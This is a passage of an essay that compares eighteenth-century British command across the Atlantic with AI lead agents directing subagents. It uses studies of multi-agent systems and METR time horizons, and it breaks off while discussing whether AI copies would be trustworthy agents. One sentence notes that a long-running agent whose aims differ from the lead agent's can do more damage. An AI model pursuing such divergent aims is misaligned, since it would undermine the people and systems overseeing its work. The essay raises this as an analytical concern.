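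The French were losing their allies and militia as well. In August the Seven Nations, the Indigenous communities allied with France along the St Lawrence, made a treaty with the British at Oswegatchie, close to Fort Lévis. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Capitulation of Montreal 1760* also describes Murray burning the farms of people who kept fighting. He told Pitt that he had burned most of the houses in the parish of Sorel and that his "Nature revolts" at having to do it. By September Lévis had about 2,500 soldiers left to face some 17,000. An ambush in the rapids could have badly damaged Amherst's force, but almost nobody opposed him there.

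The Marquis de Vaudreuil, governor of New France, proposed 55 articles of surrender. Amherst answered them within a day and refused to change his answers, although Lévis protested that the terms for his soldiers were too harsh. Amherst wrote "Refused till the King's Pleasure be known" where he did not want to commit the government, as on the privileges of the Jesuits and two other religious communities. His report reached London 27 days later, before the original of a letter he had sent on 26 August.

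### How much credit does Pitt deserve?

Kimball credited Pitt with directing the army and navy "down to the minutest details of equipment". Richard Middleton, in *The Bells of Victory* (1985), rejects the idea that Pitt ran the war single-handed. He argues that the constitution and politics limited Pitt's influence, that the margin between success and failure was very small, and that victory took teamwork in finance, supply, diplomacy and the armed forces. Jane Ridley, reviewing Edward Pearce's biography of Pitt for *The Spectator*, agrees that people have exaggerated Pitt's role, but thinks Pearce should have looked more closely at what Pitt did at his desk to prove it.

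Pitt's letters support much of Middleton's case. Pitt had to accept Abercromby, and he did not devise the plan that took Montreal. He could promise to recommend repayment, but the Duke of Newcastle, who ran the Treasury, had to find the money. Lord Anson managed the navy, and Sir John Ligonier, the head of the army in Britain, had once had Amherst as his aide-de-camp. Pitt could not simply overrule these men. In October 1760 he wanted to seize the French island of Belle-Île. Anson and Ligonier had doubts, Admiral Edward Hawke sent a discouraging report, and George II refused to let his troops go. Pitt won approval the next month, after the king's death, but postponed the expedition because it was too late in the year.

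Pitt's contribution is easiest to see in the timing and content of his orders. He sent them early, put one person in charge of each expedition and gave the colonies a reason to help. He also wrote directly to everyone whose cooperation a campaign needed. Other ministers had to supply the ships, money and regiments, but without this work those could have gone to plans that did not fit together. Amherst deserves most of the credit for the Montreal campaign, and Murray and Haviland deserve credit for knowing when to wait.

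Britain had other advantages besides good orders. Its navy had beaten the French at Lagos and Quiberon Bay in 1759, so Vaudreuil could expect little help from France. Canada had a much smaller population than the British colonies, which in this war supplied thousands of soldiers and let the army move through their territory. The British also knew that taking Montreal would leave the French with no major town in Canada.

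These advantages make it hard to say how much Pitt's method achieved. He used much the same method in 1758 and 1759, and the army on Lake Champlain did not reach Montreal in either year. By 1760 the French had lost Quebec and most of their army, and Amherst could probably have taken Montreal even if one of the smaller columns had turned back. A stronger enemy might have destroyed Murray's army in the two weeks before Amherst arrived.

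The campaign shows that separate armies could coordinate an attack despite a two-month Atlantic crossing. For this to work, London had to choose the aim in winter, send resources early and leave the rest to a commander in America. Pitt's orders for 1758 left London twelve weeks earlier in the season than Burgoyne's did in 1777. But an early start and a single commander would not have been enough without a shared objective. Howe had authority over Burgoyne's army in 1777, much as Amherst had over Murray's and Haviland's, but Amherst, unlike Howe, was heading for the same town as the armies under his command.

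## Did distance make the British war for America unwinnable?

On 22 March 1775, four weeks before the fighting began at Lexington, Edmund Burke, an opposition MP who wanted to conciliate the colonists, warned the House of Commons against trying to keep America by force. In *The speech of Edmund Burke, Esq; on moving his resolutions for conciliation*, he traced the colonists' disobedience to six causes. Five were political or cultural: their English descent, their elected assemblies, the dissenting Protestantism of the north, the pride of southern slaveholders and the popularity of legal studies. The sixth was their distance from Britain across the Atlantic. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," he said, and failing to explain a single point quickly was enough to ruin a whole system.

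Burke was describing peacetime government, and he thought a ruler could govern distant provinces but had to allow them more freedom. He said the Ottoman sultan "governs with a loose rein, that he may govern at all", and that Spain did much the same in its own provinces. A later editor, whose notes are on Econlib, objected that Burke had generalised from two bad examples, since Russians obeyed the tsar as well on the Pacific as on the Baltic. But the editor was writing after the American Civil War, by which time governments had the telegraph.

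Burke's case against force hardly depended on slow letters. An army might subdue the colonists for a moment, he argued, but "a nation is not governed, which is perpetually to be conquered". He added that war would damage what Britain was fighting for, and that a foreign enemy might join in before it was over.

Other contemporaries reached similar conclusions. John Adams, a leader of the revolution in Massachusetts, claimed that Britain had lost the war before the fighting started. Charles Stedman, who had served under Cornwallis, published a history of the war in 1794 that blamed ministers and some of the commanders. But he also admitted that no army of the time could have succeeded "in a country where the people are tolerably united" (quoted in Krieger 2021, *Why the British Lost the American Revolution*).

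### Late letters and weak armies

Distance delayed messages, but it also made an army expensive to move and feed. The economist Kenneth Boulding used the term "loss-of-strength gradient" to describe how a state's power weakens the farther from home it has to act. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". Boulding admitted in 1962 that strength was difficult to measure, and by 1989 he thought it virtually impossible, so we cannot use the gradient to measure how strong Britain was at New York. But the concept helps separate slow communication from weakness far from home, two problems that people often confuse, because Britain could have had instant messages and still been weak in America.

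Distance was a much greater obstacle on land than at sea. A transport ship that crossed 3,000 miles of ocean in seven weeks covered about sixty miles a day. Burgoyne's army covered little more than one mile a day on a blocked road through the woods. Britain could therefore put a large army on the American coast, but it had great trouble moving that army inland.

The British army had no transport corps and normally hired wagons from civilians, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Were There Really 1,500 British Wagons on the Road to Monmouth?* (2024). It could not do so in Boston in 1775, because hostile colonists surrounded the garrison. Howe calculated that he would need 3,662 horses to move 32 regiments out of the town, and 50 tons of hay and oats a day to feed the horses. Britain sent wagons for the 1776 campaign, but they left Plymouth on 20 July and took four months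 to arrive, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Francis Rush Clark's Drawing "A Country Waggon"* (2015). By then the campaign was nearly over.

### Feeding an army from Ireland

Most of the army's food came from Britain and Ireland, much of it through Cork. At the end of July 1778, the army at New York and Rhode Island was feeding 39,775 men, 4,032 women and 2,934 children, according to the Museum of the American Revolution's *Grand Forage 1778* (2016), an extract from a book by Todd Braisted. Each man's weekly ration included seven pounds of bread or flour and either seven pounds of beef or four of pork. At that rate the men alone ate 200 to 250 tons of bread and meat a week, or about a thousand tons a month. London had contracted for roughly that amount in 1775, but contractors often delivered less. Some of what they sent had rotted, and Krieger mentions 5,200 barrels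 of unusable flour that reached Boston in 1775.

The army was supposed to have six months' food in reserve but rarely did. Krieger thinks thirty days' supply was typical. Braisted's figures for New York on 14 September 1778 are better, though still uncomfortable:

| Food | Days' supply |
|---|---|
| Bread, flour and rice | 50 |
| Butter | 62 |
| Beef and pork | 74 |
| Oatmeal and peas | 167 |

The next day Clinton wrote to Germain asking for a larger reserve. His letter took about a month to reach London, and transports usually took six to eight weeks to cross to America, so most of the wait was for the food itself. Even if loaded ships had left the day his letter arrived, they could not have reached New York before late November, about three weeks after the bread was due to run out. If his letter had taken one day, the same ships would have arrived between late October and mid-November,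 just about in time.

The army still had barely enough food that winter. On 10 January 1779 the artillery commander at New York reported that food ships from Cork had arrived two days earlier, when the flour had run out. His letter is in *Official Letters of Major General James Pattison*.

Late news could also endanger food already on its way. In 1778 six food ships from Cork were heading up the Delaware River towards Philadelphia when they learned by chance that the British army had left the city. If they had not found out, New York would have been much shorter of food.

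Soldiers and horses suffered on the crossing too. Library of America's *The American Revolution* (2026) quotes John Bowater, who called his voyage to Boston "the longest and most disagreable". Curtis reports in *The British Army's Transportation Problems* that when 2,400 German soldiers crossed to New York in August 1781, 410 were sick on landing and 66 had died of scurvy. Curtis also describes Howe's voyage to the Chesapeake in 1777, which took forty days. The ships carried only three weeks' forage, and Howe's men threw many of the starving horses overboard. Curtis thinks that with more cavalry, Howe could have turned his victory at Brandywine that September into a disaster for the Americans.

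### How much of this was distance?

The food shortage resulted largely from the rebellion. Hsiung (2007), in *Food, Fuel, and the New England Environment in the War for Independence*, notes that the colonies had been exporting enough flour and wheat to feed an army of about 240,000. The British garrison in Boston, about 7,800 men in October 1775, went short because people with food would not sell it or did not dare to, and because American troops drove cattle and sheep off the harbour islands before the British could take them. If the countryside had been friendly, the army could have bought its bread a few miles away.

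Britain also managed its shipping badly. Three government boards shared responsibility for transport and often quarrelled. The navy's press gangs seized sailors from the army's supply ships, and generals in America kept ships that London wanted back, despite Germain's pleas. Ships became so scarce that the price of hiring one rose from 10 shillings a ton in 1775 to 14 shillings in 1779. Instant letters would have made it easier to complain about these problems, but the boards failed to cooperate even though they were in the same city.

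Bowler (1975), in *Logistics and the Failure of the British Army in America, 1775-1783*, argues that poor and sometimes corrupt administration of supply seriously affected operations for six years. According to Researching the American Revolution's *A Book Review* (2017), Bowler also defends Clinton, arguing that lack of food kept him near New York, whereas other historians blame excessive caution. Clinton's 50 days of bread make this plausible for 1778. But Bowler finds that the British did not develop an adequate supply organisation until 1781, the year of Yorktown. Better supply was evidently not enough by then, though it might have achieved more in 1776, when Britain had no other enemies.

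### Could Britain have won?

Historians who think Britain could have won usually point to 1776. Jeremy Black (2017), in *The Geopolitics of the American Revolution*, argues that Britain was unusually well equipped to fight overseas. It had the largest navy in the world, excellent credit and safe bases at Halifax and in the Caribbean. Three-quarters of the colonists of European and African descent lived within 75 miles of the coast, and ships could reach every major town. Washington often fought to protect cities, which gave the British repeated chances to defeat him. After several British victories around New York, his army almost collapsed in late 1776, and many people in New Jersey came forward to support the king. Washington's surprise attack on Trenton that December stopped the collapse.

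Piers Mackesy (1975), in *Could the British Have Won the War of Independence?*, blamed ineffective commanders and argued that Britain could have persevered. The historian Andrew Roberts and the retired American general David Petraeus were still discussing the question in 2023, in *The 2023 George Rogers Clark Lecture*, subtitled "How King George III Could Have Won the American Revolution".

Eric Robson took nearly the opposite view in *The War of American Independence Reconsidered*. He thought that only generals of genius, backed by a decisive and imaginative government, could have won, and that men of considerable talent had failed at an impossible task. According to Commonplace's *the art of losing*, most historians since the Vietnam War have treated Britain's military defeat as a foregone conclusion.

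Their main reason is that Britain could capture places but not hold them. England's standing army had fewer than 19,000 men in 1775, according to a volume of naval documents from the U.S. Government Printing Office (1968). Ministers asked Catherine the Great for 20,000 more, failed to get them, and turned to the German princes. The army they assembled captured New York, Philadelphia, Savannah and Charleston, but it was far too small to garrison the country in between. When British troops left a district, the local militia returned and punished anyone who had helped them. Militia also attacked the parties sent out to gather food, so without control of the countryside the army depended even more on ships from Cork.

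Andrew O'Shaughnessy, whose book *The Men Who Lost America* defends the British leaders, thinks civilian sympathies decided the war. He told Cutterham (2014), in *Andrew Jackson O'Shaughnessy*, that Britain had "an army of conquest but not an army of occupation". Its worst mistake was believing that most Americans were loyal. Ministers had some excuse, because Joseph Galloway, a prominent Pennsylvania politician, was still assuring them just before Yorktown that four Americans in five supported Britain. This information was wrong, and faster delivery would not have made it accurate.

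O'Shaughnessy also defends the generals' reluctance to use more brutal methods. Howe understood that a crushed America might become another Ireland, which already needed a third of the army to police it. Clinton saw that repeatedly occupying and then abandoning territory left loyalists helpless, as Hay notes in *Redcoat Leaders Weren't All Dolts*, a review of the book. But a general could understand the problem and still make it worse. In the Carolinas, Lord Rawdon threatened that civilians who helped his deserters would be flogged and sent to the West Indies, and Krieger thinks this turned neutral people against the British.

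In 1776 the British came close to destroying Washington's army and persuading Congress to negotiate, and the case that they could have won is strongest if that counts as winning. The case is much weaker if they also had to govern America afterwards. Black notes that Charleston returned to its allegiance in 1780, but people living beside a British garrison had good reason to profess loyalty, and the British never controlled the surrounding country for long. Kathleen Burk, in *The American Revolution 1763*, doubts that any victory would have lasted, because she thinks separation was probably inevitable even without a war.

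### The war with France, Spain and the Dutch

France entered the war in 1778, Spain in 1779 and the Dutch in 1780. Britain then had to defend itself in the Channel, the Mediterranean, the Caribbean, West Africa and India while also fighting in America. In autumn 1778 Clinton had to prepare to ship 10,000 men elsewhere, about a quarter of the people his army had been feeding at New York and Rhode Island. The next summer a French and Spanish fleet entered the Channel and delayed the food ships for America. The historian David Syrett thinks that supporting large forces across the Atlantic while facing several naval powers in Europe fatally compromised the British war effort.

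France had limited Britain's choices from the start. It was already sending the Americans money and weapons, and American privateers used French, Spanish and Dutch ports. From 1776, Britain had to protect its merchant ships with convoys. Germain wanted to blockade the whole American coast, but the navy never had enough ships to try. Ministers could have built up the fleet sooner, but they feared that France and Spain would see this as a threat and prepare for war. They did not authorise full naval mobilisation until 1778, according to Hay.

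Delay probably helped bring France into the war, because it contributed to the British defeat at Saratoga, which convinced the French that the Americans could win. If Burgoyne had kept his army, France might have waited another year or more, but it is less likely that it would have stayed out altogether. France had lost Canada to Britain in the last war and had a strong interest in seeing Britain lose its own colonies, and the Americans still had an army in the field. Saratoga also does little to explain why Spain and the Dutch joined later.

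O'Shaughnessy thinks it was almost impossible for Britain to win after 1778, but Hay concludes from O'Shaughnessy's book that the outcome remained in doubt until Yorktown. The two views are compatible if "the outcome" includes a compromise. Britain could hardly have reconquered all thirteen colonies while fighting three European powers, but it might still have exhausted the Americans and kept some of the colonies.

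### If letters had taken a day

Suppose London and its generals in America could have exchanged letters in a day. Soldiers, food and warships still move at their old speeds, messages still can't reach ships at sea, and the Americans and French don't get faster letters.

| Year | What happened | What fast letters might have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Loyalists in North Carolina rose and lost in February, before the British troops who were coming to help them arrived | The governor could have told them to wait | Bad weather, which held the troops at Cork |
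| 1777 | Howe went to Philadelphia and Burgoyne marched to Saratoga | Germain could have made them agree on a plan, or let Burgoyne halt | Terrible roads, hostile militia and American forts on the Hudson |
| 1778 | Food ships from Cork headed for Philadelphia, which the army had left | London could probably have sent them to New York | Six to eight weeks at sea |
| 1781 | Cornwallis went to Virginia and fortified Yorktown | Clinton could have stopped him, or made clear what he wanted | A larger French fleet |

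The changes in 1777 and 1781 matter most, because each might have saved an army. Even if Cornwallis had still ended up at Yorktown, Clinton could have learned of the French fleet the day after it arrived and ordered him to leave before Washington's army came. Lafayette was in the way and might have stopped him, but Cornwallis would have had a better chance of escaping in the first days of September than he had later.

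Faster letters would have helped Britain much less in 1776, when it had its best chance of winning. Howe was with his army around New York and could see that Washington was in trouble. He did not need London to tell him to pursue him. Slow letters also did not cause Howe's defeat at Trenton, where Washington surprised an isolated garrison.

Faster communication might have made some decisions worse. Germain believed in a loyal majority that did not exist, and in 1781 he was more enthusiastic about conquering Virginia than Clinton was. With a daily post, he could have ordered the conquest himself and argued against every attempt to withdraw troops. Philip II had asked for "almost hourly" reports from the Armada, and Germain might well have done the same. Clinton could have explained his difficulties sooner, but Cornwallis's cheerful letters would have reached Germain just as quickly. Linklater,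 reviewing O'Shaughnessy's book, blames Germain for issuing conflicting orders and leaving the lines of command unclear. A faster post would not have corrected those faults.

Britain's earlier conquest of Canada also makes it hard to blame slow mail for the whole defeat. Letters took about as long to cross the Atlantic then, but most colonists were on Britain's side. Black, by contrast, emphasises distance when he compares the American war with other revolts. Britain suppressed risings close to home, in Scotland in 1715 and 1745 and in Ireland in 1798, while America was the first of several European colonies across an ocean to rebel successfully. Distance probably did matter in these cases, but troops could also reach Scotland and Ireland far more easily, so the comparison cannot show that slow messages were the reason Britain lost America.

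If letters had traveled quickly, Britain would probably have avoided at least one of its two great surrenders. This could have changed how the war ended, because Lord North's government lost control of Parliament only after Yorktown. The British still held New York and Charleston then, and with Cornwallis's army intact they might have fought on and bargained for better terms. But to recover all thirteen colonies, they would still have needed enough soldiers to hold the countryside, or enough Americans willing to hold it for them.

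## What delays would an AI directing distant agents still face?

### When the telegraph reached the Crimea

Seventy-four years after Yorktown, while Britain and France were fighting Russia in the Crimea, their ministers gained a way to reach a distant army within hours. Peterson recounts in *The Queen's Messenger* that The Times had taken twenty days to print its correspondent's account of the battle of Balaclava, about 1,600 miles from London. The engineer R. S. Newall then offered to lay a telegraph cable under the Black Sea from Varna, in what is now Bulgaria. His ship landed the cable near Balaclava on 13 April 1855, and by the end of the month coded messages were passing between the army and the two capitals in about five hours.

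Some generals did not welcome the cable. General James Simpson, who took command of the British army that summer, reportedly spent up to fourteen hours a day answering requests for information from offices in London, and exclaimed that "the telegraph has upset everything!" His French counterpart, General Canrobert, received orders as well as questions. In one of his first telegrams, Napoleon III made him recall troops who had already sailed to attack Kertch, and Canrobert resigned the command two weeks later. His successor, General Pélissier, also had to listen to the emperor's advice, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Diplomats complained too. The ambassador Sir Horace Rumbold deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of men who had once acted for themselves, and the Foreign Office's senior official thought the telegraph tempted people to answer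 hastily when they ought to consider their reply.

All these men had lost some independence, so they were not neutral judges. Admiral Sir Edmund Lyons thought the cable had shortened the war by two or three months. But Simpson's trouble is easy to believe. Slow post had limited how many questions London could usefully ask, and once the cable removed that limit, a general with no staff for the work had to answer the extra questions. This overloaded the commander at the front, whereas in Philip II's system the king had been overloaded.

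### How long a signal takes

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a message takes at least 0.1 seconds to get there and a round trip takes at least 0.2. Cable detours and equipment along the way add a little, but the actual delay is usually still well under a second. An eighteenth-century exchange between London and America took about four months, some fifty million times the 0.2-second minimum.

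An AI system also needs time to work out its answer. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If it writes 100 tokens a second and needs 1,000 to think and reply, it takes ten seconds, fifty times as long as the signal's trip around the world and back. Deliberation would then take up 98 per cent of the decision cycle, whereas most of the cycle between London and New York was spent on sailing.

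Faster computers would shorten the deliberation, but the signal still could not travel faster than light. If the same model thought a thousand times faster, it would answer in a hundredth of a second, and the signal's travel time would make up 95 per cent of the cycle.

A system that thinks faster therefore loses more decisions to each second of delay. The number it could have made while waiting for a reply is its decisions per second multiplied by the round trip in seconds. The rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison easy:

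| Who is waiting | Time per decision | Round trip | Decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister in London, for a reply from America | one day | 120 days | 120 |
| An AI, for a reply from the far side of the Earth | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 |
| A much faster AI, for the same reply | 1/600 of a second | 0.2 seconds | 120 |
| An AI on Earth, for a reply from Mars | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | 120 |

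The Mars figure is for a middling distance. A radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to get there, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. If an AI on Earth made a decision every ten seconds, it would make about as many decisions while a signal travelled to Mars as Lord George Germain did while a letter travelled to New York.

A delay matters only if something happens during it that calls for a decision. A bridge under construction will look much the same after 0.2 seconds, however much a very fast AI has thought while waiting for news of it. But events can move faster when other fast systems are involved. If an opponent's software changes a computer network's defences every few milliseconds, an attacker's agent in the same building can respond to each change, but a centre on another continent sees every change too late. The centre would then have to give the local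 agent discretion, for the same reason that Pitt gave it to Amherst.

### When the link fails

Average delays also don't show the worst cases. The Crimean cable stopped working in December 1855, and Newall found that someone had cut through its outer wires with a sharp instrument. He repaired it immediately, but a modern opponent could keep cutting a cable or jamming a radio link until the agent's instructions were no longer useful. Americans had done much the same to Burgoyne by hanging his messengers.

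A jammed link creates the same uncertainty as a lost letter. If the centre sends "attack at noon" and hears nothing, it can't tell whether the order or the reply failed to arrive. Asking for a confirmation does not fully solve this, because the agent can't know whether its confirmation arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they have agreed. In practice, if faults are random, repeating a message many times makes failure unlikely, and a computer can repeat a message thousands of times in a minute, whereas a government could send perhaps three copies of a letter. But repetition doesn't help if someone blocks every copy, so a distant agent still needs orders for what to do when it hears nothing.

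### What a lead agent can read

An AI directing distant agents can still be overloaded even when its communication links are fast. In current systems, an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, repeatedly until it finishes a task. A lead agent can divide a large task among subagents.

The AI company Anthropic described one such system in June 2025, in *How we built our multi agent research system*. The lead agent analyses the user's question, devises a strategy and launches several subagents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The subagents explore different aspects of the question and then condense "the most important tokens" for the lead agent, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon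 Willison. The lead agent works mainly from those condensed findings.

On Anthropic's own test of research questions, a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. The team did especially well on questions that split into independent searches, such as finding all the board members of a long list of companies. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that such teams were less effective on tasks whose parts depend closely on each other, such as coding.

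If 100 subagents each read a million tokens and send back a 2,000-token summary, the lead agent reads 200,000 tokens, or one five-hundredth of what its subagents have read. A context window of a million tokens can hold 500 such summaries, after which the lead agent must shorten or drop one to fit another. The lead agent also depends on each subagent to recognise what is important, much as Philip depended on the secretaries who summarised his papers. A subagent that does not know what the others have found may leave out a detail that would have explained their results.

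A lead agent can run out of time to handle reports before it runs out of space for them. If each subagent reports every five minutes and the lead agent needs ten seconds for each report, it can keep up with thirty subagents. With forty, the backlog grows by ten reports every five minutes. After an hour, 120 reports are waiting. If the lead agent handles them in order, a new report waits twenty minutes, which is 6,000 times as long as a signal takes to circle the Earth.

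An AI system's operators can start more copies of the lead agent, a remedy Philip did not have. Thirty middle managers could each supervise thirty subagents, 900 in all, and report to a single lead agent. But each finding would pass through two summaries. If each summary lost one important fact in ten, the lead agent would miss almost one in five. The middle managers also could not settle everything among themselves, because each would know only about its own thirty subagents.

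### Central and decentralised teams compared

Alternatively, the agents can talk to each other directly. This removes the bottleneck at the centre but creates many more conversations. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. A lead agent with a hundred subagents needs only a hundred links, but it has to handle all of them itself.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements in a controlled experiment. It tested a single agent against four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, a centralised team under a lead agent, a decentralised team whose members debated with each other, and a hybrid of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and the same maximum number of reasoning steps so that a team could not win just by thinking more. The experiment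 used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. One model was withdrawn before it could be run on two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed on five of the six sets:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 |
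| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work with many software tools | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 |

On the sixth set, which involved running computers by typed commands, a lead agent lowered the success rate from 34 to 28 per cent.

The kind of task mattered far more than the choice between central and decentralised control. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. When a lead agent split this work into three jobs, the subagents that researched the recipe and checked the inventory only added messages. The Armada was more like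 the Minecraft tasks, because Parma's boats could not leave until someone had driven off the Dutch.

Averaged over all six sets, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, whereas Anthropic reported a gain of 90.2 per cent. Anthropic's result was better partly because it chose a task that suits parallel work, as the financial tasks did here. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its agents use fifteen times more tokens, so its team of agents may have won partly by doing more work.

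Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They used models current in 2025, and better models now pass that mark on many more tasks. That weakens the case for splitting up work that one agent could do alone. The finding matters less for command at a distance, where the work is already in several places and somebody has to coordinate it.

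Checking by a lead agent probably helps, though by much less than the most striking evidence for central control suggests. Coordination failures caused 17.2 times as much extra work for independent agents as for a single agent, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. The centralised figure was apparently lowest because the lead agent caught mistakes before they spread. But the teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and the measure of extra work did not predict success once Kim and colleagues had controlled for other factors.

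No team in the experiment had more than four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger groups that built software applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The team size that used the fewest tokens per agent on these tasks may not be the one that produces the best software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this with the growth of firms, which also gain from size up to a point, and recommends weighing what each extra agent adds against the resources it requires.

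Messages in these experiments arrived almost instantly, but the teams that did worse than a single agent still lost time and information by dividing the work and summarising it. Germain would have had the same problems even with a telegraph.

### How much work can a lead agent hand over?

A lead agent can read fewer reports if it gives each subagent a bigger job. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how big a job a model can manage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by timing human experts on each task, recording which tasks the model completes and fitting a curve to the results. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the human.

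*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure and put the best models at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks in November 2026. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a human about a working week, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact lengths are uncertain, partly because METR had to estimate most of the human times for its new, longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but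 changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

This makes delegation more attractive. A lead agent that could trust a subagent only with one-hour tasks would have to divide a 40-hour job into 40 pieces, check each result and write the next instructions. If the subagent can do the whole job, the lead agent writes one instruction and reads one report, so it can supervise many more subagents.

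But the same change lengthens the time before the lead agent learns of a mistake. Suppose the subagent works five times as fast as a human, finishing the 40-hour job in eight hours, and reports only at the end. If it misunderstood its instructions in the first minute, the lead agent finds out almost eight hours later, even though a warning could have arrived in a tenth of a second. More frequent reports would shorten that gap, but the lead agent would have to read them.

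A 50 per cent chance of success is also low for a plan that needs several agents. If five subagents each have an even chance and all five must succeed, the plan works about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it works about a third of the time. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated, which may not be true. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting roughly two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have helped with only some of the failures.

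METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is usually less tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff set may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller.

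Models also do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal notes that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard, which every model had clearly missed a year earlier. Many of the decisions that governments left to their commanders also depended on judgement. In August 1777 Burgoyne had to choose between waiting at Fort Edward and marching on, and nobody could have checked his answer until it was too late.

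Even a perfect score on these tests would not be enough to justify delegation, because a time horizon measures only whether an agent can do what someone asks. An agent that can work alone for longer can also do more damage if its aims differ from the lead agent's.

### Moving and building things

Philip, Pitt and Germain mostly ordered physical work. If Pitt's orders for 1760 had arrived instantly and everything else had taken just as long, the Montreal campaign would have been only 18 per cent shorter. An AI commanding Burgoyne's army would still have had to build forty bridges on the way to the Hudson.

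Machines have since cut these times too, though by much less than they have cut message times. A cargo ship that makes 15 knots crosses the Atlantic in a little over eight days, about six times as fast as the packets of 1777. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its full design strength. Researchers running a medical trial have to wait to see whether patients recover. An AI that designs a machine in an afternoon still needs someone to make the parts, test them and often get a regulator's approval, and after each failed test someone has to make and test parts again.

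An AI could shorten some of these waits by preparing for them. It might store parts near where it will need them, as Britain kept a squadron at Halifax over the winter of 1759–60, or build several designs at once and discard those that fail. Both cost more than waiting and require a good guess about what will happen.

Fast messages can even make slow movement worse, by letting a commander change plans mid-journey. Napoleon III's telegram reached Canrobert in time to turn the Kertch expedition around, so the troops had sailed for nothing. An AI that reconsidered its plan every ten seconds would have about 72,000 chances to redirect a ship during an Atlantic crossing. Each change would use up fuel and time, so the AI would usually do better to keep the ship on its original course.

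## Would copies of one AI be more reliable agents than generals and viceroys?

An AI directing distant agents could use copies of itself, which no king could do. Copies are separate running instances of the same model, each with its own task and information. A copy has no estates, no relatives to promote and no patron at court, so it seems to lack most of the motives that made generals and viceroys hard to trust.

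### The case for copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a future Google run by AIs as capable as any human. The company replaces all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies can plan every product, check every change to the code and answer every customer, all according to one vision. Patel argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, because they would all share the firm's goals and have the judgement to see what matters most.

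Patel also expects copies to share knowledge far better than people can. A human organisation spends years teaching newcomers and loses much of what they know when they leave. In the firm he imagines, a central AI would send out specialised copies and later reabsorb what each had learned. The copies could exchange the model's internal numbers instead of sentences, which he thinks would mean "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

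Charles V would have found agents like these very useful in 1544. A copy of Antonio de Mendoza could have arrived in Lima knowing everything Mendoza had learned in nine years of governing New Spain. It would have gained nothing by favouring the settlers and would have had no quarrel with the judges if they were copies too.

The history of empires seems to strengthen the case. European states held colonies around the world for centuries when letters travelled no faster than a sailing ship, so slow messages alone do not prevent control. One reply is that this worked because governors and the ministers who sent them shared a doctrine, with similar schooling, loyalties and ideas of what the empire was for. A king who wrote only that morale needed improving could therefore roughly predict what his governor would do. A governor with a very different outlook might try to improve morale by displaying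 severed heads at the city gate, and the king's objection would arrive months later.

If that reply is right, copies should do well at a distance, because they share far more than schooling. But Germain, Howe and Burgoyne were all British officers who sat in Parliament and wanted to put down the rebellion, and they still failed to agree on a plan.

### What principal-agent theory implies

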